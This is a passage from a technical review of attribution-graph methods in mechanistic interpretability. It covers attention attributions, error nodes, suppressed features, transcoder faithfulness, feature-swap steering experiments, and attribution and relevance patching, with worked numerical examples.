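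In the World War II question, the heads that carry the answer attend to tokens with "correct answer" features. Part of this preference comes from the query-side bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and a multiple-choice context strengthens the tendency. The researchers suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B and, in other runs, also added them to option A or C. They report that the changes in the model's answer support this account.

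QK attributions could not fully explain how the model recognises 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features seem to draw on features for 1945 as the year the war ended and for "end of World War 2" in the question, but error nodes hide the details. QK attributions therefore help explain how the model chooses the option, but leave its recall of the date partly unexplained.

The clearest example of what an ordinary edge leaves out is a pair of questions about bananas. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In the first graph, the answer depends on a feature for plausible properties of things, and in the second, on a feature for discordant statements. Both of these features get strong input from features on the word "banana". The "banana" features differ somewhat between the prompts, but those differences don't explain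 the opposite answers.

The difference was in the attention heads. One group attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another does so when it doesn't. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one only in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". They had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and then compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. The same heads also seem to help check sums such as "18+5=23".

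### What remains unexplained about attention

A QK attribution explains one position's score, but the attention that position receives also depends on the scores of the other positions. Suppose option C in the earlier example also had a "correct answer" feature of the same strength. Option B would still score 4.5, with the same attributions, but its share of the attention would fall from 97% to about 50%. The method also computes attributions for the other positions, but a researcher has to inspect them by hand to find the ones that mattered.

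Another gap is that part of the attention score doesn't come from features, because many models modify queries and keys according to the tokens' positions. If a text mentions two aunts, position may decide which name the model copies. Kamath and colleagues leave the effect of position for future work. The number of feature pairs is also large, since a single head has 10,000 for every pair of positions when a hundred features are active on each side.

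*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains an existing model further to make its attention sparse, then builds graphs with cross-layer transcoders. The sparse version of GPT-2 needed 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original to account for 90% of the attribution. In a case study on the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", the sparse model needed five heads, while the original needed more than forty. Computing a graph took minutes instead of hours. However, the graph explains the retrained model, which may attend to a token for different reasons than the original did.

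### When the trail ends at an error node

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware, written with scrambled spelling and random capitals. The model refused, and features related to refusal were active just before its reply. On the scrambled words, almost all the nodes were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request as harmful.

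The transcoder had probably seen little text of this kind in training, which would explain the poor reconstruction. Researchers can still compute influence scores for such a graph, but the scores mostly rank features that became active after the model had recognised the request. Writing the request in normal spelling would probably give a clearer graph, but that graph wouldn't show how the model read the disguised text, which is the step that needs explaining. The problem also affects ordinary prompts. Lindsey and colleagues report that in many cases error nodes are too common for researchers to trace the important circuits.

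The standard replacement and completeness scores help here. Ameisen and colleagues use them to flag prompts on which their method performs poorly, and a graph full of error nodes should have a low replacement score at least. But both scores describe the whole graph, so they may hardly change if the graph leaves out what drives one crucial feature.

A researcher can calculate a replacement score for that feature alone by starting the backward walk there instead of at the logit. In the five-node graph, F2 gets 75% of its input from F1 and 25% from the error node E, and F1 gets 80% from the token T and 20% from E. A walk from F2 therefore ends at T with probability 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, compared with 0.75 for a walk from the logit. In the World War II graph, the same calculation for the "correct answer" features might show how much of their input is unexplained.

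Having more active features also makes a high replacement score easier to reach. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) uses 100 prompts to compare four ways of limiting how many features are active. The transcoder with the worst reconstruction had the second-highest replacement score. It had 452 active features per token, compared with 360 for the highest-scoring transcoder. The paper attributes the high score to this larger number, because more features give influence more paths that avoid error nodes.

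Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that a graph using all of a model's MLP neurons as its features would have a replacement score of 1, because it would have no reconstruction errors, but nobody could read it. A score of 0.6 can therefore be more reassuring for a graph with 50 features per token than for one with 500.

### Features that stayed off

Some answers depend on a feature being inactive. Ameisen and colleagues studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku makes up facts, and found that features for familiar people and for questions with known answers suppress its "can't answer" features. On a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features have an activation of zero, so all their outgoing edges are zero and the graph leaves these features out.

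Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +6 from features that respond to questions and −9 from a feature for a familiar name. Its pre-activation is −3, so it stays off and the model answers. With an unfamiliar name, the −9 is absent, so the feature has an activation of 6 and the model declines. The graph for the familiar name omits the inactive feature and its −9 input. The name feature's influence score therefore includes its contribution to the answer but omits its role in preventing a refusal.

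If the answer depended on a feature being inactive, no score shows that the feature is missing from the graph. An inactive feature contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so leaving it out creates no error. Even a graph with a replacement score of 1 could lack the feature whose inactivity made the answer possible.

Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name (such as Michael Jordan) and one with an unknown name (such as "Michael Batkin"). They focused on features that were active on at least one prompt of each pair. Researchers can then add a candidate feature to the graph in which it is inactive, because the backward pass starts from the feature's encoder vector, which is the same whether or not the feature is active. In the example, this would reveal the edges of +6 and −9 and so show what suppressed the feature.

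Adding an inactive feature to the graph doesn't give it an influence score, because its outgoing edges are still zero. To find out whether it matters, a researcher has to switch it on, or remove whatever suppresses it, and see whether the model's answer changes.

Paired prompts can only reveal differences that the researcher thought to create. Comparing a known name with an unknown one can uncover "can't answer" features, but not a feature that would become active only if the question were in another language. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that paired prompts require a hypothesis in advance, which loses one of the main advantages of attribution graphs, that researchers can explore them without one.

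They also suggest ablating active features and recording which inactive ones switch on. In the example, removing the name feature would activate the "can't answer" feature. But if two name features each supplied −9, the pre-activation would be −12, and removing either one would only raise it to −3. Single ablations would therefore miss a feature that has two strong suppressors.

Looking at connections across many prompts doesn't solve the problem either. To filter out interference, researchers keep only the connections between features that are active together. If one feature reliably keeps another off, the two are never active together, so the filter deletes their connection. In their August 2025 review, Lindsey and colleagues still listed how to find important suppressive connections as an open question.

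### The step between Copenhagen and Denmark

A transcoder can also reproduce the right outputs while skipping a step the model performs. This may have happened in the earlier Copenhagen example, where Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other in the per-layer graph but not in the cross-layer one.

Some merging is harmless. In many models, the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and normalisation then scales down what earlier layers wrote, so the model has to keep amplifying information for later layers to read it. If seven Copenhagen features only pass on the same information, a single cross-layer feature is a fair summary. But Copenhagen and Denmark are different concepts, and a graph that merges the interactions between them into one step hides how the model gets from one to the other.

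The training objective encourages such merging. Ameisen and colleagues' penalty on active features is

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

where $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ is a single long vector that joins all the output vectors of feature $i$ in layer $\ell$. Suppose that two features are active with an activation of 1, and that each writes a vector of length 1 to one layer. While the penalty is still roughly linear, they cost 1 + 1 = 2 units. One feature that writes both vectors costs only √2, or about 1.4. For strong activations the tanh levels off at 1, so the comparison becomes 2 to 1. An early feature that also writes what a later step would have produced is therefore cheaper than a separate feature for that step.

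*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the effect in a toy model that computes a logical function in a known sequence of steps. The cross-layer transcoder matched the model's behaviour but replaced the sequence with several parallel one-step routes.

The question about the capital of the state containing Dallas shows how this could distort influence scores. Suppose a cross-layer feature for "Dallas" writes "Texas" to one layer and "Austin" directly to a later one. The graph might still contain a Texas feature, but it would have no influence on the answer, because "Austin" no longer depends on it. If the original model derives "Austin" from "Texas", the scores would be correct for the replacement model but wrong for the original. Swapping Texas for California would then change the original model's answer but not the replacement's. The actual graph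 for Claude 3.5 Haiku did contain influential Texas features, and the swap changed the model's answer, so cross-layer transcoders don't always skip such steps.

The replacement score is misleading as a check for missing steps. Skipping steps makes paths shorter, which tends to raise the score, as in the two "telephone" graphs. A researcher who picked the graph with the higher score would therefore be picking the kind more likely to skip steps.

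Comparing graphs from both kinds of transcoder can show that they disagree, but not which one is right. The Copenhagen–Denmark exchange occurs in the per-layer replacement model but may not occur in the original model. A researcher could test this by suppressing the Denmark features in the original model and checking whether later Copenhagen features weaken. The patching range would have to end before those later features, because otherwise the clamped MLP outputs would block the effect.

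Another possible check is to try unusual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues note that a transcoder with no error on its training data could still have learned a different function from the model's, so its errors might become large on unfamiliar inputs. If small changes to a prompt make the error nodes much larger, that is a reason to distrust the original graph.

### Can training make transcoders more faithful?

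Per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder on a model that replaces every number in its input with its absolute value. The model can compute each absolute value separately with two neurons, since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero. On random inputs, the transcoder learned almost exactly this solution.

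Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear 5% of the time. The transcoder learned an extra feature that activates on this input as a whole and outputs the whole answer. This lowers the sparsity penalty because one feature is active instead of three. But the model doesn't treat $p$ specially, so the transcoder had memorised something that the model had not.

The output for $p$ is correct either way, and the difference appears only when the input changes. If the first number in the input falls from 1 to 0.9, only the first number in the model's output changes. A memorising feature might compute $p \cdot \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, which gives (1, 1, 1) for the input $p$ but (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) for the changed input. In an attribution graph, all three inputs would seem to contribute to each of the three outputs.

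Olah proposes *Jacobian matching*, which trains the transcoder to respond to small changes as the MLP does. The ideal penalty compares the two matrices of derivatives entry by entry, but this is too expensive. A cheaper version compares their effect on random vectors $v$:

$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v\|^2$$

Adding this penalty removed the memorising feature from the toy model, although some remaining features were still slightly distorted. A transcoder might also get around the penalty by learning features that have large weights but are barely active, which changes its derivatives with little effect on sparsity.

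A perfect match between the transcoder's derivatives and the MLP's may not be desirable. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also represent other concepts, the MLP's derivatives include small effects on those other concepts, and a clean transcoder should leave them out. Olah describes the note as very preliminary and asks readers to treat it like an informal talk at a lab meeting. It is evidence only that the problem can be reduced in a simple case.

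A graph can differ from the model's computation without being unfaithful in this sense. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for addition instead show many separate features for particular combinations of digits. Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the trigonometric method. If they are right, the graph is a clumsy description of the real mechanism. Olah treats clumsiness as a separate and less serious problem, because a clumsy description makes the model harder to understand but isn't false.

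Researchers can also avoid the trained replacement. Shabalin and Piotrowski built attribution graphs directly from MLP neurons and used one to study expressions of distress in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. A language model filtered the candidates, and the resulting graph contained neurons related to distress and apology. Because neurons are part of the original model, training can't introduce units that the model lacks, but the edges still rely on a linear approximation. On 30 prompts, with 10 to 100 active units per token, Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons, but another family of transcoders did not.

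## Do the most influential features control the answer?

Features with high influence are poor tools for replacing one answer with another. In the June 2026 version of *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Giuseppe Birardi and Gonçalo Paulo report testing this with about 45,000 interventions on Gemma-2-2B. They tried to make the model answer "Austin" to questions about the 49 states other than Texas. Groups of features chosen by meaning succeeded for 40 states, while the best set chosen by influence succeeded for 6. Part of this gap comes from the experiment's design, and part may arise because influence doesn't measure what such a swap needs.

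### Grouping features by their responses

For each prompt, such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the researchers built an attribution graph with a public cross-layer transcoder and kept the features up to a cumulative influence of 0.95. Another language model then wrote four or five *probe prompts*, short sentences about the same concepts. The probe prompts for a question about Wilmington included "The capital city of Delaware is Dover" and "A state in the United States is Delaware".

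Software recorded where each feature was most active on these sentences and assigned it a role by fixed rules. A feature that always peaks on the same word is a detector for that word. A feature from layer 7 or later that peaks on function words, such as the "is" before an answer, probably promotes the next word, so it gets a label like "Say (Austin)". Features with diffuse activity count as relationship features, and most of the rest count as concept features. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. The researchers tuned the rules on a few pilot prompts and left them unchanged for the main experiment.

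### How a swap works

A swap uses a prompt about one entity and tries to make the model give the answer for another. In one example, the model would normally say that the capital of the state containing Fort Wayne is Indianapolis. Birardi and Paulo multiplied the activations of its Indiana features by −2 and amplified Minnesota features with a multiplier of 20. The model then began its answer with "St", as in St. Paul. They let attention patterns change, so the test includes effects that an attribution graph omits.

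A swap succeeds if the target answer appears in the model's output. The matching rule is lenient, since a single word such as "Harper" counts as "Nelle Harper Lee", but it applies equally to the controls.

Removing the original answer is much easier than producing the new one. Intervening on random sets of features removed the original answer in 74% to 88% of cases, depending on the subject of the questions. In three of the four subjects, this removed it more often than intervening on the labelled groups. With interventions this large, the loss of an answer is weak evidence that the chosen features produced it.

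The researchers used two main controls:

- **Random sets** contain as many features as the labelled groups, spread over the layers in the same way, but none from any concept group. They test whether any equally large disturbance would switch the answer.
- **Influence-matched sets** contain the highest-ranked features, taken from the top until their total influence reaches that of the labelled groups. They test whether influence alone would have found suitable features.

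Random control sets may have much less influence than the labelled groups. Influence-matched control sets contain fewer features than those groups, because a few top features can have as much influence as a hundred ordinary ones.

### Switching the answer to "Austin"

The Dallas experiment also included a human baseline, a set of 22 features that a Neuronpedia user had sorted into five groups in a public graph. The suppressed features were the same in every condition, about 1,250 per source state on average. Only the amplified features differed:

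| Amplified features | Number per attempt | Total influence | States switched, of 49 | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 96.5 | 0.067 | 40 | 30.1% |
| Human groups | 4.0 | 0.014 | 38 | 26.2% |
| Top 10 by influence | 10 | 0.051 | 3 | 6.1% |
| Top 21 by influence | 21 | 0.073 | 3 | 6.1% |
| Top 100 by influence | 100 | 0.146 | 6 | 12.2% |
| Top 200 by influence | 200 | 0.197 | 1 | 2.0% |
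| Human groups, labels shuffled | 3.4 | 0.004 | 0 | 0% |

The top 21, 100 and 200 features had 1.09, 2.17 and 2.93 times the influence of the automatic groups. The top 100 are the closest comparison because they are also about equal in number to the automatic groups. The totals also show that the features were ranked by influence rather than cumulative influence, which is easy to mistake for it in Neuronpedia's files. Ten cumulative scores near the cut-off would add up to several units, not 0.051.

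However, the count of states exaggerates the gap, because the automatic groups got seven attempts per state and the top-influence sets got one. The labelled features fall into three fields (the city in the question, the state that links it to the answer, and the capital), which can be combined in seven ways, and a state counted as switched if any combination succeeded. Per attempt, the automatic groups succeeded 30.1% of the time and the top 100 features 12.2%, a ratio of about 2.5 instead of nearly 7.

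Extra attempts can't explain the whole result, because the shuffled human groups also got seven attempts and never succeeded. They used the same 22 features as the human groups, so the labels must help pick features that work together.

The features that worked weren't necessarily low in the influence ranking. Influence averaged about 0.0035 per feature for both the human groups and the top 21. About 90% of the top 21 features belonged to one of the automatic supernodes.

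Separating these features made a large difference in an earlier run of the experiment, where Birardi and Paulo gave the top-influence sets the automatic labels and tried their fields in different combinations. The top 21, 100 and 200 features then switched 63%, 69% and 82% of the states, whereas amplifying each set as a whole switched 6%, 12% and 2%. Birardi and Paulo discarded the earlier run because the labels had helped, which is right if the question is whether influence alone is enough. But the run also suggests that the top-influence sets contained features that could produce "Austin", mixed with others that interfered.

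### Results for four kinds of question

The main experiment covered four kinds of two-step factual question. The table gives the percentage of swaps that succeeded, with a search for a suitable steering strength in every condition:

| Question | Labelled, best of seven | Labelled, all fields at once | Random, best of three | Influence-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 72.8 | 43.1 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
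| Author of the book featuring a character | 77.8 | 15.6 | 0 | 4.4 |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 50.0 | 25.8 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| First name of a painting's painter | 16.1 | 11.1 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

The second column is the fairest comparison with the influence-matched sets, because both use one set of features per swap. The labelled features still do better, but their rate in the books domain falls from 77.8% to 15.6%.

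The best-of-seven and influence-matched figures come from a direct comparison in the paper's appendix, where the products row contains an error. The row lists 132 pairs, with 44 swaps that only the labelled features achieved and none that only the influence-matched features achieved. That is a difference of 33 percentage points, but the appendix gives 48.9. The row's percentages fit a total of 90 pairs. Over all 132 pairs, the labelled features succeeded in 41.7% of swaps, so their advantage is large with either total.

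For paintings, the comparison covers only 56 of the 90 pairs. Only the labelled features succeeded on eight of these, and only the influence-matched features succeeded on three. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.23). According to the paper's main text, the labelled features produced more successful swaps than both controls in all four domains, but for paintings the evidence that they did better than the influence-matched control is weak.

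The random results for US states are also inconsistent. The appendix gives an average success rate of 4.6% for a single random set at the standard strength, but only 0.7% for the best of three sets with a strength search. The best of three can't be worse than the average of one, so either the two figures were scored differently or there is a mistake. Even three times 4.6% would be far below the rate for labelled features.

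### How much comes from picking the best attempt?

The best-of-seven figures show how often at least one combination worked, not how often a researcher would succeed with a combination chosen in advance. For US states, the best single combination, state and capital features, succeeded in 43.6% of swaps at the standard strength. Picking the best combination separately for each pair raised this to 69.8%, and also searching for a better strength raised it to 72.8%.

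The software also chose the strength of each swap by checking whether the swap succeeded. If a multiplier of 20 failed, it tried other values from 0.1 upwards and stopped at the first success. If none worked, it tried six more values in the range where the output changed fastest. With all labelled fields amplified together, this search raised the success rate by between 2.3 and 11.7 percentage points. The controls got the same search, so it can't account for most of their disadvantage.

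Using a single combination for each domain is a stricter test than choosing one for each pair. Without a strength search, the best combination succeeded in 66.7% of swaps for books and 34.1% for products, still far ahead of the influence-matched sets. For paintings, it succeeded in 6.7%, slightly below the 7.1% of the influence-matched sets. The labels therefore keep a clear advantage in three domains under the stricter test.

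In the books domain, success depended heavily on which features were combined. Swapping book and author features together succeeded in 66.7% of cases, but adding the character features reduced this to 5.6%. The researchers explain that the input features encode what the model reads, while the others encode what it should produce. A poor combination can disrupt the output, as in a swap from Minnesota to Florida. With all three fields amplified, the model's first token was "Beach", and the probability of "Tallahassee" rose to about 30% only three tokens later. Choosing features by influence does not prevent such combinations, because early features receive credit from everything downstream of them.

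Birardi and Paulo suggest another reason, that the most influential features are the "loudest" but not the most informative. "Loudest" is doubtful, because in their own experiment with Facebook as the target, influence and activation were negatively correlated (−0.36), so more influential features tended to have weaker activations. A multiplier adds less to a weakly active feature, which could put a set chosen by influence at a disadvantage. But the top 1, 3, 5 and 10 features also failed at multipliers of up to 200, while all 67 together succeeded, so weak steering can't be the only reason.

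### Influence on an answer versus on a contrast

A swap changes which capital the model names, but influence also reflects the effect of features that make the model name a capital at all. Similarly, in the Michael Jordan graph, one route promoted sports in general and another promoted basketball in particular.

Suppose two features contribute to the logits on the Dallas prompt as follows:

| Source | "Austin" | "Sacramento" | "the" |
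|---|---|---|---|
| Capital feature | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Texas feature | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything else | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| **Total logit** | **7** | **4** | **3.5** |

The capital feature has an influence of 4/7, or 0.57, on "Austin", and the Texas feature has 0.43. The capital feature's higher score is reasonable, because without it the logit for "Austin" would fall to 3 and the model would continue with "the".

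On the matching prompt about Oakland, a California feature raises "Sacramento" by 3 instead. Amplifying the capital feature tenfold would raise both capitals by 36, so the answer would still be "Sacramento". Suppressing the California feature and adding the Texas feature would switch it to "Austin". The capital feature is the most influential, and the model can't answer either question without it, but amplifying it doesn't help swap the answers. A failed swap therefore shows that influence is a poor guide to which features switch the answer, but it doesn't show that the most influential features have no effect.

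Real graphs appear to contain many such shared features. Birardi and Paulo compared the Dallas and Oakland graphs and found 119 features that appeared in both with the same label. These accounted for about half of the influence in each graph, while features that appeared in only one graph accounted for about a fifth. Another 29 appeared in both under different labels, including 15 labeled "Say (Austin)" in one and "Say (Sacramento)" in the other. Birardi and Paulo treat that change of label as appropriate, but a feature that is active before both answers may promote capitals in general, in which case the shared portion could be larger than half.

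Shared features are unlikely to explain everything, though. Features with the same label in both graphs held 53% of the influence on average for US states but only 25% for books. If they were the main obstacle, influence-matched sets should have done better on books, but the success rates were almost identical, at 4.2% and 4.4%. The harm done by the character features is another possible explanation, because those features are specific to one book.

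### What would a logit-difference target change?

A researcher can ask for the influence on a contrast by starting the graph from the difference between two logits. The edge from a source $s$ to the difference between answers $A$ and $B$ is

$$A_{s \to (A-B)} = A_{s \to A} - A_{s \to B}$$

In the example, the capital feature's edge is 4 − 4 = 0 and the Texas feature's edge is 3 − 0 = 3, so the Texas feature now gets all the influence.

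The subtraction has to come before the edge weights are converted to absolute values and normalised into shares. Otherwise, the capital feature would have an influence of 0.57 on "Austin" and 1 on "Sacramento", where it is the only source. Subtracting those scores would suggest that the feature raises the "Sacramento" logit more, although it raises both logits equally.

Subtracting the vocabulary average from each logit, as Hanna and Ameisen do, is not enough here because it leaves most of the capital feature's contribution in place. That feature raises the logits of capitals but not ordinary words, so it barely changes the average.

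A logit difference doesn't remove shared features from the rest of the graph either. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 3 units from the capital feature and 3 from the Texas feature. "Say Austin" contributes to the difference, so each of its inputs gets half of its influence. But the capital feature is just as active on the Oakland prompt, so swapping in its activation from that prompt would change nothing.

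To remove it there too, the score has to compare prompts as well as answers. It can use the change in activation between the two prompts in place of the activation itself:

$$(a_s - a'_s)\,w_{s \to t}$$

If the capital feature has an activation of 5 on both prompts, the difference is zero. The Texas feature might have an activation of 5 on the Dallas prompt and 0 on the Oakland prompt, so its contribution would remain. The resulting score is better for finding what distinguishes the two answers, but it would leave out the capital feature, which both answers depend on.

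Two experiments would show why the top-influence features fail. The first would repeat the swaps with features ranked by their influence on the difference between the target and source answers, with the same number of attempts for every ranking. If these swaps succeeded, the problem was the graph's target. If they also failed, the cause might be harmful input features or errors in the influence scores. The second would suppress only the features with the most influence on the original answer, at ordinary strength, and compare the fall in that answer's logit with the fall from suppressing random sets of the same size. A much larger fall would show that the features matter for the answer even if they can't switch it.

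### Has anyone tested this?

No published study appears to have compared the two rankings on the same swaps, although the circuit-tracer library of Hanna and colleagues accepts a logit difference as a target. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) builds transcoder graphs whose target is the score of a linear probe instead of a token's logit. The probe is a direction in the residual stream that indicates whether a concept is present, so the graphs trace what makes the concept detectable and do not show why the model prefers one answer to another.

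The closest test of a contrast uses neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied subject-verb agreement in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They combined a contrast between prompts, such as "The parents" and "The parent", with a contrast between outputs, "are" and "is", by multiplying each neuron's change in activation between the prompts by its estimated effect on the logit difference between the two verbs.

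When Arora and colleagues set all but about 200 neurons to their average activations, those 200 reproduced nearly all of the logit difference. Setting only those 200 to their averages removed nearly all of it. Averages preserve much of what the sentences have in common, so both the ranking and the test focus on what differs. A contrastive ranking can therefore find neurons that control a contrast. Arora and colleagues did not compare this ranking with one for a single answer, and their attribution score is not node influence.

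Other studies apply the same idea to different parts of the model. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) looks for components whose activations change between a prompt about France and one about Italy in the direction that separates "Paris" from "Rome". *Contrastive Projection* (2026) translates a model's internal states into vocabulary words and finds that "hot dog" and "cold dog" each give mostly common function words. From layer 8 on, subtracting one state from the other gives words such as "crispy" and "delicious". Shared signals can therefore hide the differences between prompts, but this result concerns whole internal states, not features ranked by influence.

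Choosing the contrast is harder when the question has no obvious alternative answer. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied language models' mistakes on standard benchmarks, building graphs for the difference between the logits of a wrong token and a correct one. The nodes were internal states, not transcoder features. Replacing the wrong token with the correct one had to lead the model back towards a correct response, and the two logits had to differ by more than 1. The researchers found suitable pairs for 40.7% of the failures in mathematics but only 17.0% of those in long tasks for AI agents. Even with these pairs, they found the attributions informative for only some failures.

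## Do other scores pick out the features that matter more accurately?

Several other scores avoid some of the weaknesses of node influence. Most compare two prompts and keep the sign of each feature's effect, and a few account for how features act together. No published study appears to have tested these scores against node influence on the same features of a language model, so it is unknown whether they rank features more accurately.

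### Measuring every swap or estimating it

*Activation patching* measures a node's effect directly. A researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, such as one that gives the city as Barcelona and asks for the country, and on a reference prompt with Beijing in its place. They then rerun the clean prompt with one node's activation set to its value from the reference run. If $\mathcal{L}$ is a measure of the output, such as the log-probability of "Spain", the node's effect is

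$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}(\text{clean run with } n = n_{\text{ref}}) - \mathcal{L}(\text{clean run})$$

Like other comparisons of two prompts, this method finds what distinguishes the two answers, but it requires a separate run for each node. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a single 1,024-token prompt in a 70-billion-parameter model.

*Attribution patching* estimates all these effects at once, by multiplying each node's change in activation by the gradient of the output measure in the clean run:

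$$\hat{I}(n) = (n_{\text{ref}} - n_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Unlike the gradients used in an attribution graph, the gradient here also passes through the attention patterns, so it includes effects that node influence leaves out. But the method assumes that the output responds linearly.

Kramár and colleagues found two situations in which this assumption makes the method miss important nodes. One is saturated attention. Suppose a head splits its attention between two positions, and the first has an attention score 6 higher than the second, which gives it 99.75% of the attention. The softmax curve is nearly flat there, so the gradient gives a predicted drop of about 2 percentage points if the first position's score is lowered by 8. Its share would actually fall to about 12%.

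The other problem is cancellation, where the direct and indirect effects nearly offset each other. If a swap changes the output by +10 directly and by −9 through later layers, the total effect is 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by a tenth, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1. In two of the three worst cases that the researchers repaired, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times as large as the total.

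They correct the first error by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after that. To correct the second, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates. A node whose paths have opposing effects then keeps a high score, as it does with node influence.

Kramár and colleagues worry more about missed nodes than about overrated ones, because one extra run is enough to expose an overrated node, while finding a missed one could mean patching every node. By that standard, adding up opposing paths, which can overrate a node, is a less serious error of node influence than leaving out attention, which can cause a node to be missed.

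The researchers compared methods by counting how many runs each needed to find and confirm the nodes with the largest effects. This measures accuracy at the top of the ranking, which can be hard to see in a rank correlation over all nodes. Attribution patching outperformed every alternative they tried on models of up to 12 billion parameters, and the corrections improved it further. Their nodes were neurons and parts of attention heads, so the result may not hold for transcoder features.

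### Replacing the gradient

*Relevance patching* keeps this procedure but replaces the gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. That older technique passes the output's value backwards through the network, dividing each node's share among its inputs by fixed rules. Some of these rules conserve the total, so the inputs of a node with a relevance of 4 receive amounts that add up to 4. Node influence also divides each node's score completely among its inputs, but it discards the signs first.

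The change can make the estimate much more accurate. In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared both estimates with activation patching on indirect object identification (IOI), the name-completion task mentioned earlier. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching, and the two methods used the same amount of compute. Shabalin and Piotrowski later used relevance patching to build their attribution graphs from neurons.

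However, swapping a whole MLP output changes the model much more than swapping one feature, and a straight-line estimate gets less accurate as the change grows. Relevance patching may therefore have less error to correct when the nodes are single features.

### Two scores for transcoder features

Chen and colleagues tested this when they adapted both methods to cross-layer transcoders in April 2026. Their version of attribution patching, *Feature Attribution Patching* (FAP), scores feature $f$ at token position $t$ as

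$$S(f,t) = \sum_s \left(\Delta a_f(t)\,W_f^{(s)}\right)^{\top} \nabla_{h_s(t)}\mathcal{L}$$

where $\Delta a_f(t)$ is the difference in activation between the two prompts, $W_f^{(s)}$ is the vector that the feature writes at place $s$ in the residual stream, and the last factor is the gradient there. Suppose a feature's activation differs by 4 and it writes to two layers. If the dot products of its output vectors with the gradients are 0.3 and 0.2, its score is 4 × (0.3 + 0.2) = 2. FAP keeps the $K$ features with the largest scores, ignoring signs.

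A second version, *FAP-Synergy*, reconsiders features near the cut-off. For each one, it samples eight features from the securely selected core and computes each pair's synergy (what the two recover together beyond their separate effects). It takes the median, divides it by the partners' median individual effect, and adds the result $z_{\text{syn}}$ to the feature's standardised score $z_{\text{base}}$:

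$$S'_f = z_{\text{base}} + 3\,\max(0,\,z_{\text{syn}})$$

Because of the maximum, a feature's score rises when it has synergy with other features but doesn't fall when it is redundant. In Llama-3.2-1B, the feature for tokens that start with J narrowly missed being selected under plain FAP, but was selected with its synergy bonus. Its stronger synergies include one of +0.156 with a layer-5 feature for given names.

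Chen and colleagues compared these scores on IOI and on a second task, completing the documentation of a Python function. The table gives the KL divergence (lower is better) between the original model's predictions and those of a replacement model that keeps only 50, 100 or 200 features per prompt.

| Features selected by | IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | IOI, Gemma-2-2B | Docstring, Llama | Docstring, Gemma |
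|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation size | 1.59 / 1.52 / 1.32 | 1.29 / 1.25 / 1.18 | 0.88 / 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.43 / 0.43 / 0.43 |
| Activation patching | 1.26 / 1.24 / 1.22 | 0.81 / 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.78 / 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.40 / 0.40 / 0.39 |
| Relevance patching | 1.32 / 1.15 / 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.75 / 0.53 | 0.80 / 0.72 / 0.55 | 0.42 / 0.37 / 0.31 |
| FAP | 1.33 / 1.13 / 0.85 | 0.91 / 0.74 / 0.52 | 0.78 / 0.69 / 0.53 | 0.41 / 0.36 / 0.30 |
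| FAP-Synergy | 1.22 / 1.12 / 0.85 | 0.82 / 0.73 / 0.52 | 0.74 / 0.68 / 0.53 | 0.40 / 0.36 / 0.29 |
| *Standard deviation* | 0.41–0.69 | 0.28–0.59 | 0.12–0.17 | 0.09–0.12 |

Synergy helps mainly at 50 features, where it lowers the divergence on IOI by 0.11 for Llama and 0.09 for Gemma. The spread between prompts is several times larger, but with 2,000 prompts the average is precise to about 0.01, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. At 100 and 200 features, the gain shrinks to 0.01 or less. When Chen and colleagues tuned the method at 100 features, the best setting lowered the divergence by 0.001.

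Relevance patching has no clear advantage over plain FAP. It is slightly better on IOI at 50 features and slightly worse almost everywhere else in the table. With 400 features, the three methods are within 0.03 of one another, and with 800, relevance patching is level or slightly ahead. The large gain for whole MLP outputs did not appear with transcoder features.

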